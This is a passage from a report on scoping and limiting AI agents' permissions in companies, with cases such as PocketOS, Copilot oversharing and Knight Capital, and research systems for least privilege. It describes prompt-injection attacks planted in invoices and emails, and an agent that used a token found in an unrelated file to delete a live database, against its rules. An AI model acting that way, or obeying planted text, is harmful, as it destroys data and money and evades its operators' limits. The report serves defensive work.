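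Several lessons that Surden drew from such cases apply well to a company's access rules. The absence of a rule does not mean that anyone judged the conduct acceptable, since policymakers may never have had to consider it. Protection that relies on effort can also fail suddenly when a new technology reduces the effort required. Effort also blocks harmless conduct along with the harmful kind. The analyst's slow pace prevented anyone from copying all 40,000 supplier records to sell them, but it also prevented a useful search for suppliers entered twice. A company that replaces the lost barrier with a rule can be more precise, for example by allowing the search for duplicates but excluding bank details from it.

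In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how far an agent can weaken "practical obscurity", the protection people have when identifying them is possible but too expensive to do broadly. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify each person. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. It took minutes to do work that could take an investigator hours, and cost $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers note that people who had linked their profiles were probably easier to find than those trying to hide. They attribute the loss of protection to lower cost, since a skilled investigator would have recognised the same clues.

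### Workplace assistants and overshared files

Inside companies, the clearest examples come from assistants that search an employee's files. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view. But many employees can view far more than anyone intended, because colleagues shared a site with the whole company years ago or nobody reviewed a group's membership. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which Copilot reveals to an employee that she is about to lose her job while helping her plan her quarterly goals.

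The sketch is fiction, but Michael Bargury, the technology chief of Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. His explanation, which is close to Surden's, is that the designers of permission systems assumed enough friction would deter curious people, but agents do not get tired or frustrated. Zenity sells software for controlling agents, and Bargury did not say how many cases it had seen.

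An Australian government trial of Copilot in 2024 independently supports the claim that assistants expose old mistakes, though it gives little indication of how often. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* records that some participants could open documents they should not have had permission to access, often because staff had not classified or stored them properly. One agency's representative called this a governance and data management problem, "not a Copilot issue".

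Vendors' surveys show how common the underlying mistakes are. In Syskit's survey, 41% of organisations had SharePoint sites open to all staff without restriction. Poireault reported that only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions before they deployed AI tools. Although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4% could have given an external auditor a complete access report within an hour. An auditor should therefore ask for the report itself rather than accept an assurance that somebody knows who has access.

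CoreView, which sells Microsoft 365 security, found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it could expose confidential data (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*). This is better evidence that organisations are worried than that Copilot has caused harm. According to TechRadar, the security company Concentric AI found that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. That figure comes from Concentric AI's own customers, and it includes many records that the user may have had every right to see.

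Microsoft advises organisations to fix oversharing before Copilot and agents amplify it. It offers a weekly check of an organisation's 100 most active SharePoint sites for sensitive files and overly broad sharing links. Administrators can also hide chosen sites from Copilot and search, according to a Microsoft notice. This deliberately restores some of the effort once needed to find a file. It is a reasonable stopgap, but everyone who had permission to open the hidden files keeps it, so the organisation still has to correct the permissions.

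An agent can also pass on what it finds to people who have no access at all. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on simulated office tasks, such as writing to a manager or an outside partner. Each task typically involved four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see. Depending on the model, the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed sensitive information least often, but it also passed on the least necessary information, only 53%. The models, which included GPT-5, are now more than a generation old, and the tests did not measure how often employees make the same mistake. Still, an organisation estimating an operator's reach should include everyone the agent can write to, because a person who drafts an email by hand at least has the chance to reconsider each sentence.

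### PocketOS and a deletion nobody could interrupt

In April 2026, a single request from an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, which ran in the programming tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It authorized the deletion with a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, unaware that it could also delete volumes. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

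Nobody could have prevented this by watching the agent and pressing a stop button. In the formula's terms, the agent took one action, whose value was the company's whole database. The agent's hourly pace made no difference, and a cap of one deletion a day would not have helped. The loss depended on a permission PocketOS had never meant to grant, the lack of any pause before the deletion took effect, and whether anyone could recover the data.

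At first the data seemed to be lost, along with its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. Crane restored the service from a three-month-old copy and spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours and said that Railway took two days to recover the data.

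Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS could therefore recover nearly all of its data, though its customers had still lost a working Saturday. Other losses may have been greater. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased months of work.

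Crane blames Cursor, which advertised protection against destructive commands, and Railway, whose API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane says the listed rules match those in Cursor's documentation and the project's settings. This suggests that written instructions were in place and failed to prevent the deletion.

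Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists cover a single workspace or project. Such a token might still have been able to delete the live database if it covered the project containing the database. To be safe, a token for changing domains would have to exclude deletion altogether.

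Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, which Tom's Hardware took as a partial admission of fault. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have left time to reverse it.

Others put more of the blame on PocketOS. Computing reported that users on X argued PocketOS should not have trusted an agent with critical work. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticised both Railway's over-powerful tokens and PocketOS for storing one in its code. These explanations are compatible, since a token without deletion rights, a token kept out of the agent's reach or a delay on the API would each have prevented the loss.

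### Whether speed is a risk in its own right

Some engineers think the real problem is bad permissions, and that the speed of agents distracts from it. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a developer's command line or an automated build. Madden (2026), writing for the database toolmaker Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such losses "tool failures" and not really agent failures. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* makes a similar case about assistants. On this view, a bad permission is dangerous whoever uses it, and an organisation that corrects its permissions has dealt with the risk.

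That is largely right about the size of the loss at PocketOS. A careless developer or a faulty script with the same token could have deleted the same database just as quickly, but either would have been less likely to do so. A developer who wants to change a domain name has no reason to delete a volume, and a script performs only the steps in its code. The agent searched for a token and used it in a way nobody had considered. Abdelwahab concedes much of this, writing that agents move faster, take more turns and act in ways less closely connected to what people ask for.

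The argument fails for the payables company, where the permissions are correct. The agent's job is to release payments, which requires access to every invoice it will pay. Even if the company removed the export function, narrowed access to supplier records and closed every unused account, the exposure would still be $9.6 million with four hours to stop, because the agent could still make mistakes in the actions its job requires.

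Speed also has benefits that the exposure figure leaves out. The analyst would need 83 working days to clear the queue of 5,000 invoices, while the agent needs a little over four hours. Suppliers would get their money sooner, and the company could avoid late fees. Slowing agents to a person's pace would remove most of the reason for using them.

A stronger objection is that agents can also speed up detection and repair. A second agent could compare each payment with its invoice as the payment goes out, instead of a colleague doing so the next morning. If that cut the time to stop from four hours to five minutes, exposure would fall by 98%, to $200,000. This would still be more than three times the manual figure, but the company might accept it in return for faster work.

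The checking agent would need information that the paying agent does not control. If both read the same invoice with the same planted instruction, both may accept it. The checking agent would also need a way to halt payments, because an alert that waits in someone's inbox does not shorten the time it takes to stop them.

Agents might also help repair damage. They can quickly do work like Crane's day of matching bookings against payment records and emails. But Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to fix it, so the agent that caused the damage is a poor choice to repair it. Working quickly also doesn't help if a backup is missing or a bank won't return a payment. And no repair can undo a disclosure, because an employee who has read the redundancy plan will remember it.

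## Cutting a role down to what the agent's task needs

The payables agent could make $9.6 million of wrong payments in four hours partly because it had access to all 5,000 approved invoices. Suppose the analyst tells it to "pay this week's approved invoices", and 300 invoices from 220 suppliers fall due this week. The agent doesn't need access to the other 4,700. If the company limits its permissions to those 300, the most it can wrongly pay is about $600,000 (300 × $2,000), however long it runs and however many copies work from the same list.

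*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's permissions to what its current task needs, instead of granting them permanently, and requiring explicit authorisation for any wider permissions.

### From the role to the task

1. List everything the operator's role allows. The list should come from the systems themselves, because descriptions leave things out. PocketOS, for example, did not know that its token for web domains could also delete its database.
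2. Remove what the task does not need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) names five places to cut: the tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool at all, the details of each call (such as the recipient or amount), the data that comes back, and the authority that a sub-agent receives.
3. Split reading from changing. The agent can study the invoices with a read-only token and get a second token when it is ready to pay. If an invoice contains a planted instruction, the agent then reads it at a moment when it cannot pay anyone, though the text may still influence it later.
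4. Set apart actions that nobody can undo. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, rank unnecessary actions by whether someone can reverse them and whether they affect other people. A reversible read within the user's own account has a weight of 1, while an irreversible action that moves money has a weight of 27. Releasing a payment belongs in the top group, so it should have its own permission, to which the company can attach further checks.
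5. Grant the rest for the length of the task only. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) goes further and suggests that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation.

For the payables agent, the result might look like this:

| The analyst's permission | Does the agent keep it? | Limits for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Read approved invoices | Yes | The 300 due this week that are not on hold |
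| Read supplier records | In part | Names and payment terms of the 220 suppliers, without bank details |
| Release payments of up to $10,000 | Yes, with a separate token | One payment per listed invoice, for the invoiced amount, to the account on file |
| Email suppliers | No | |
| Export supplier records | No | |

The finance system should draw up the list of 300 before the agent starts, from due dates and hold markers. If the agent drew it up, a planted instruction could add to it. The disputed supplier's small print about releasing all outstanding payments then has no effect, because the held invoices are not on the list. The list doesn't stop the agent from paying an invoice that somebody approved by mistake. It also adds little for a company that can stop the agent within five minutes, since the agent would make only 100 payments in that time.

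A limit in the written rule can also be missing from the token. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the credential allows the agent to send any mail, so the mail service would accept a message to anyone. Similarly, if the payables token allows only the general action "release payments", the finance system will accept all 5,000 invoices. An auditor can test this in a copy of the system that moves no money, by having the agent try to pay an invoice that is not on the list.

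### Rules written by hand

The table above took some knowledge of how payables work, and someone with that knowledge can write rules for each recurring task in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that enforces such rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call, and ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule for the payables agent could allow the payment tool only when the invoice is on the list and the amount matches.

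A model can also draft Progent's rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent works. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to forward it but can't, because no rule allows it to send email.

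The drafting model could also fall for the planted text, so Progent compares every revision with the rules it would replace. A revision takes effect immediately if

calls allowed by the new rules ⊆ calls allowed by the old rules

Otherwise, it needs approval. A deceived model can therefore propose wider permissions but cannot grant them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, a model drafted the rules, and the researchers automatically approved every change that widened the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule revisions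 would have needed approval.

Rules the researchers wrote themselves reduced the ASB figure to 0%. But they were experts working with a known set of tools, so the result is evidence of what good rules can do and doesn't show how often an administrator will write them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls writing such policies by hand error-prone. Progent also relies on whoever approves a wider rule, and it does not check the text an agent writes to its user, so a planted instruction could still produce a misleading summary.

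### Usage logs

A company can use logs to find out what a task needs without asking an expert. It collects several weeks of past records of the task, notes which permissions were used, and grants those. Sharma, Lin and colleagues point out that researchers have compared granted rights with used rights for decades, in Android apps and later in cloud roles. The analyst's log would probably show no exports of supplier records, so the company could remove the permission to export them with little risk.

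Logs are less reliable as a reason to grant a permission. An agent's log records what the agent did, which may be more than the task required. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. If the payables agent read all 40,000 supplier records last month, a rule based on its log would allow it to do so again. The analyst's own log avoids that problem, but unless each entry identifies the task, it mixes the weekly payments with the analyst's other work.

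### The agent's plan

An agent can also submit a plan before it starts, so that other software can work out the permissions. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, do this using the permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish. Each permission covers certain methods, which are individual operations such as reading or deleting a message. MiniScope chooses the cheapest set of permissions that covers the plan:

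minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that every call in the plan has at least one chosen permission that covers it

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope chooses permission v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of methods v allows. The calculation is necessary because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods work with more than one permission.

MiniScope then prompts the user to allow the chosen permissions once, for the session, or always. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks every call. Suppose an agent has permission to read email, and one email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope has to request permission to delete email, which gives the user a chance to notice.

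Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications and compared MiniScope's choices with those of five models given the same plans. Three commercial models, including GPT-5, found the smallest set of permissions in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. These models are old now, but the calculation is quick and costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to leave it to a model. The researchers also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods when its advertised functions needed 32, and the extra permissions let it delete email.

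MiniScope lets a legitimate plan proceed if the user approves it, but giving approvals takes the user's attention. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope also relies on users to judge those requests well and on each service to describe its permissions accurately. It does not restrict the details of a call within a granted permission, so the payables agent could release any payment once the user had approved "release payments".

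*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the smallest set may not be unique either. Suppose a finance system offers access to invoices in two bundles, one with supplier contracts and the other with staff expenses. Neither bundle contains the other, so the company has to choose which to expose. Counting the methods each bundle allows is a poor way to choose, because a bundle with one method that deletes records would rank as safer than a bundle with thirty harmless search methods. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute other measures.

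A more basic problem is that the plan itself may ask for too much. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has to prepare a report. It can process approved records on the company's own systems, or it can retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Both plans produce an adequate report. The second really does need all of its permissions, but the task does not. They would therefore have the system look for a plan π such that

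π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

where Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g to quality q, A(π) is the authority a plan needs, and G is what the agent already has. If no such plan exists, the system can ask for more authority or settle for a lesser result.

The payables agent faces a similar choice when it checks for duplicate invoices. It could search all 40,000 supplier records for companies entered twice, or compare invoice numbers and amounts among the 300 on its list. The first search may catch more duplicates. Whether that justifies the extra access depends on the quality the company wants, which can't be determined with a permission calculator.

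### A model that reads the request

Unusual tasks have no prewritten rules and no logs. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose having a separate model write the rules when the request arrives. Their system, Conseca, gives this model the request and some context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as email addresses and file names. The model never sees the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could plant instructions. The model gives a reason for each rule it writes, and ordinary code enforces the rules.

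For the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the model allowed the agent to send email only from the user's account, to company addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line. It prohibited deleting email, which the task did not require.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried 20 file and email tasks, five times each:

| Rules | Tasks completed (average of 20) | Stopped inappropriate actions? |
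|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |
| No changes of any kind | 0 | Yes |

With Conseca, the agent therefore failed about one in seven of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Some failed because the rules denied steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent could not find another way. The last column depends mainly on one planted email containing a request to forward messages about security problems. With Conseca, the agent forwarded them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

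Keeping untrusted material from the model protects it but also limits it. If a manager's email describes the work, the model has to write the rules without that description. It also has to write them without being told the organisation's customs. For "pay this week's approved invoices", the right rules depend on whether the week ends on Friday or Sunday and how the company handles disputes.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how many more permissions can be removed from an ordinary role when a model also reads the request. The study used 600 made-up tasks from six departments of a fictional company, with 15 possible permissions. Noyan trained a small model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100, counting the most dangerous permissions three times. Department roles alone removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions,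 and adding the model raised this to 84.4%.

The combined system mistakenly withheld a permission that the task needed in 23% of cases. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a limit of 10% for real use, and no version of the model met it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, but it gave at least one unnecessary permission in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at a similar setting.

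The four methods work best in combination. A weekly payment run is predictable enough for handwritten rules, and past logs can show whether those rules would have blocked anything. Plans and model-written rules suit rarer tasks, where a wrong denial does less harm than in a weekly process. Whatever the method, the agent should not make the final decision. AWS's security guidance lists relying on an agent's own judgement, with no independent check, as a common mistake.

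### Attaching permissions to resources

An agent may be able to reach the same calendar through a programming interface and a web page, and a rule about the first doesn't cover the second. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) therefore attaches each permission to a resource, such as a month in a calendar, and an action, such as reading, rather than to a tool.

In a demonstration of AC4A, the user gives an agent permission to read the calendar for June 2026. The agent can check availability in June, but AC4A blocks a request for July. It also blocks an attempt to add an event on 29 June, because the agent has permission to read events but not to create them. The same permission works in the browser, where AC4A hides the parts of the page that the agent isn't allowed to see.

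For each call, the application reports which resources and actions the call needs. AC4A subtracts what the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. This makes step 3 of the procedure more precise. Sharma and Grossman separate permission to create from permission to write, so an agent can add an appointment without being allowed to change or delete existing ones.

A banking task in *Ajar* shows why this level of detail matters. An agent reads a landlord's letter and has to raise the rent payment to 1,200. Planted text in the letter tells it to redirect a different regular payment to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that names only the tool must allow both or block both. A permission to change the amount of the rent payment allows only the rent increase. Progent can make the same distinction through conditions on the tool call, but someone has to repeat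 them for every tool that can change a payment.

AC4A has gaps that matter for payables. It cannot easily express an amount limit, because the application would have to define purchases under $200, for example, as a separate kind of resource. Its permissions also last until someone removes them. If a user lets an agent change one calendar event, the agent could later use the same permission to delete another event on the same date. Each check would be correct, but *CreepScope* (2026) observes that correct checks on single calls do not guarantee least privilege over the life of a grant. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a few chosen scenarios and did not measure how often it blocks legitimate work.

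### What narrowing cannot contain

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of misuse narrower permissions can prevent. The system gives each agent a grant that specifies its holder, the purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many times it may delegate further. Each sub-agent gets the same permissions as the agent that delegated to it, or fewer. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant that came from it.

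In one DelegateGuard example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and asks a sub-agent to format the summary. A planted clause instructs the sub-agent to send the contract's restrictions to an outside address. DelegateGuard blocks this because the address is not among the permitted destinations. It also stops the sub-agent from creating a helper with wider access and from continuing after the user has cancelled the task, neither of which a plain list of permitted destinations would prevent.

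Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 attacks on five office workflows, using a small open model that often followed planted instructions. Without controls, 38 attacks leaked data. With DelegateGuard, 9 did, and the agents completed all 45 matching tasks that involved no attack. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read, and the planted text got it to include the secret in a comment.

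The researchers prove that this weakness exists in any system whose monitor checks who is acting, for what purpose and where the data is going, but not the content or amount of the data. Such a monitor can't distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret. Since it must allow the first, it will also allow the second. Narrowing the grant further helps only if it removes the channel, which the task needs.

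In a related test, a program that checked outgoing content for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, which involved sending confidential data to people entitled to it. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend using content checks only where outsiders can see the destination.

The payables agent has a channel like this if it writes the reference text on each payment. A planted instruction could make the agent put a competitor's prices in the reference, and the supplier would read them on its bank statement. The invoice, amount and account would all be correct. The company can remove most of this risk by having the finance system fill in the reference from the invoice number.

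### What narrower permissions cost

Blocked work usually shows up first as repeated denials of the same call, half-finished tasks, or staff quietly finishing the work by hand. A sensible-sounding rule can cause this. In Noyan's experiment, one rule meant to prevent leaks removed web access from any agent that could also read uploaded files. Every department could read uploaded files, so applying the rule to whole roles blocked 28 of 90 legitimate tasks in the data department, though none of the 28 needed an uploaded file. A rule that acts only when an agent tries to use both permissions would avoid the problem, though Noyan did not test one.

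Companies can find many such errors by running new rules in observation mode, where the system records what it would have blocked but lets the work continue. Tighter control does not necessarily reduce the amount of work agents complete. Sharma, Lin and colleagues compared five systems on AgentDojo. Two of them left almost the same amount of unnecessary access open, but the task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with the slightly tighter one.

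A company that creates a new role for every task soon has too many. Twenty recurring tasks in three regions would produce 60 roles for a department of perhaps a dozen people. The signs of having too many are roles with nearly identical names, roles with a single member, and managers who confirm long lists without reading them. Reusing a template avoids most of these problems. The payables department needs only one template for paying invoices, which the finance system fills in each week with a new list.

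Rules go out of date when the software they cover changes. Sometimes this is obvious because the agent can no longer do something it did before. Sharma and Grossman say AC4A's most significant practical limitation is the need to maintain the descriptions that link calls to resources. It is harder to notice when an outdated rule allows too much. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same, so the old rule still allows every call. Each rule therefore needs an owner who retests it when a tool changes, including with calls it should block.

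Staff also widen permissions to get their work done. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests, adding a single outside destination for convenience let 30 of 45 attacks through, although the monitor worked as before. Other mistakes in the grant, such as a missing permission to send data, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks, the sort of failure that leads people to grant too much next time. MiniScope's "always allow" button makes it easy to grant too much. So does an optional AC4A mode called YOLO, in which a model works out the missing permissions and grants them without asking.

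An auditor can look for rules that apply to "all" records, exceptions with no end date, and permissions that someone added minutes after a denial and never removed. The auditor can also measure how long a legitimate request for wider access takes. Suppose the agent is not allowed to read the credit notes for some of this week's invoices, and an exception takes two days to approve. If the payments are due today, the analyst may run the agent under their own login, which restores all the access the company had removed.

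## Limiting volume, value and time, and stopping an agent

The analyst's role limits each payment to $10,000. An analyst releasing 60 payments a day by hand can therefore pay out at most $600,000 a day. The agent can process the queue of 5,000 invoices in four hours and ten minutes, so the same limit would let it pay out $50 million if every invoice were for $10,000. The actual queue totals $10 million. A role determines whether someone may release a payment, but for an agent the company also has to limit the number of payments, their total value, and how fast it releases them.

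The list of 300 invoices due this week already limits the total to $600,000. But some tasks have no such list, and $600,000 may still be more than the company can afford to lose.

### Permissions that run out

The idea of a permission with a count attached is older than AI agents. In their 1997 work on task-based authorization, Roshan Thomas and Ravi Sandhu objected that ordinary access control treats a permission as something a person keeps until an administrator removes it. In their model, a permission becomes active when a step of a task begins, and lapses when the step ends or the permission has been used up. They added two elements to the usual three:

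ordinary permission = (subject, object, action)

task-based permission = (subject, object, action, usage and validity counts, authorisation step)

For the payables agent, one such permission might be (agent, invoice 1041, release payment, one use, Tuesday's payment run). The permission no longer exists once the payment has gone out.

Jaehong Park and Sandhu developed a broader model, called usage control, in 2004. It lets a system repeat its decision while someone is using a resource, and it lets each use change the facts on which the next decision depends. A prepaid account works this way:

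allow a payment of v only if balance ≥ v, then set balance = balance − v

Repeating the access decision during a job matters for longer jobs. If a supplier goes on hold halfway through a payment run, the system can end the agent's permission to pay that supplier before the run finishes.

Neither model determines how large the balance should be. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, addressed that question in a 2004 report on military secrets. JASON recommended first deciding how many secret documents the country could tolerate losing in a year, then increasing access until the risk reached that level, according to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). The scientists thought it was a mistake to try to minimise risk, because the only way to eliminate it is to stop all operations.

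The report proposed giving organisations a budget of tokens, each representing a fixed amount of risk, and requiring tokens for each access. The number required would depend on the transaction. Showing a document once on a secure screen to someone with clearance is less risky than giving that person a paper copy, according to a passage quoted in The Washington Times (2004). By the same reasoning, an agent that looks up one supplier should use less of its budget than an agent that exports the whole supplier file. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) later experimented with access control that puts a number on risk.

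A payables department can set an agent's limits by working out how much the department could lose in one incident without serious harm. Most of its risk is already in dollars, so this is easier than pricing the risk of a leaked secret, which takes a lot of guesswork.

### What each limit bounds

The company can choose among several kinds of limit, and each bounds a different part of the exposure formula.

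| Limit | Payables example | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment | $10,000 | Value per action |
| Cumulative cap | The agent pauses after $60,000 until someone has checked the payments | Value per action × number of actions, even if nobody notices a problem |
| Rate limit | $10,000 a minute | Value per action × actions per hour |
| Session budget | One total for a task, shared with any sub-agents | Items reachable in that task |
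| Expiry | The agent's permission ends after 30 minutes | Hours to stop |
| Delayed execution | Payments leave at 4 p.m. | Unrecoverable share, if someone cancels in time |
| Automatic suspension | The finance system blocks the agent after three payments to one supplier in a minute | Hours to stop |

The usual way to enforce a rate limit is the token-bucket algorithm. (Its tokens are only a way of counting, and have nothing to do with login tokens or JASON's risk tokens.) A bucket holds at most b dollars and refills at r dollars a minute. Each payment takes its own value out of the bucket, and a payment has to wait if the bucket doesn't hold enough. In any period of t minutes, the agent can therefore pay out no more than

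b + r × t

Suppose b is $60,000 and r is $10,000 per minute. The company can lose up to $110,000 if it takes five minutes to stop the agent, and up to $2.46 million if it takes four hours. The agent would need about 16.6 hours to pay the whole queue.

A simpler limit, such as $600,000 an hour with the count reset on the hour, would let the agent spend $1.2 million in half an hour, by using one hour's allowance just before the reset and the next just after it.

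A rate limit gives people time to notice a problem, but it doesn't help much if nobody is watching. A cumulative cap works even when nobody is watching, but it also interrupts good work. It makes sense to use both.

An agent can make many payments before its credential expires. The payables agent's token lasts 30 minutes, long enough for 600 payments worth $1.2 million. In Silverlock's ledger example, the agent's authority lasts ten minutes, which would still allow 200 payments at the same rate. Renewing a credential should not reset the agent's budget.

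Delaying execution does little harm when the deadline allows it, and it gives people time to catch mistakes. For example, an agent could prepare payments all morning and the finance system could hold them until 4 p.m. If a colleague finds a mistake at 3 p.m., they can cancel the batch before the company loses any money. The delay prevents a loss only if someone checks the payments before they are released.

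The finance system must enforce automatic suspension before the action takes effect, because a message asking the agent to stop is just more text for the model, which may not obey it. Silverlock warns that an agent can read a table and send it to an outside address before a control designed for human activity has finished sampling. Sensitive triggers can also respond to legitimate activity. For example, a supplier who sends three genuine invoices would set off the trigger listed in the table.

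### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock trading moved from people to fast software well before payables did. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives a detailed account.

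The program split each customer's order into smaller ones. In late July, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not retest the old function. When customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending smaller orders even after the customer's order was complete. It made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

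Knight did have a limit of $2 million on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, but going over it did not block any orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. At the average pace, those positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

Staff were supposed to make up for the missing link. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen gave no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but staff did not usually read emails of that kind.

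Technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made matters worse because those servers then began running the old function too. The technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect the program from the market.

Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying most of the findings. It was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC (2013) had adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that are reasonably designed to block three kinds of order before they reach the market:

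- Orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance.
- Orders that exceed limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period.
- Orders that look like duplicates.

All three controls have close equivalents in payables. The company can cap total payments for each operator and for the whole department, limit payments within any period of a few minutes, and reject a second payment for the same invoice. The rule also requires the broker to review its controls regularly and its chief executive to certify them every year.

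The rule already applied to Knight at the time of the loss. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. It prevented that mistake from recurring but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The comparison has limits, because every order Knight's program sent had a price, while many of an agent's actions, such as reading a file or sending an email, have no obvious dollar value.

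### Budgets in recent agent systems

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) scores actions that have no price, and these scores work much like JASON's prices. Each resource gets a score between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems it affects (40%), how hard the effect is to reverse (40%) and how sensitive the data is (20%). Changing one user's calendar entry scores 0.14, editing a shared team document 0.40, sending an email outside the company 0.78, and changing a live database 0.88.

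An agent's session has a ceiling on its total score. A sub-agent starts with everything its parent has already spent, and by default gets a ceiling 30% lower. Suppose the ceiling is 2.0 and the agent has sent one outside email:

agent's remaining budget = 2.0 − 0.78 = 1.22

sub-agent's remaining budget = (0.7 × 2.0) − 0.78 = 0.62

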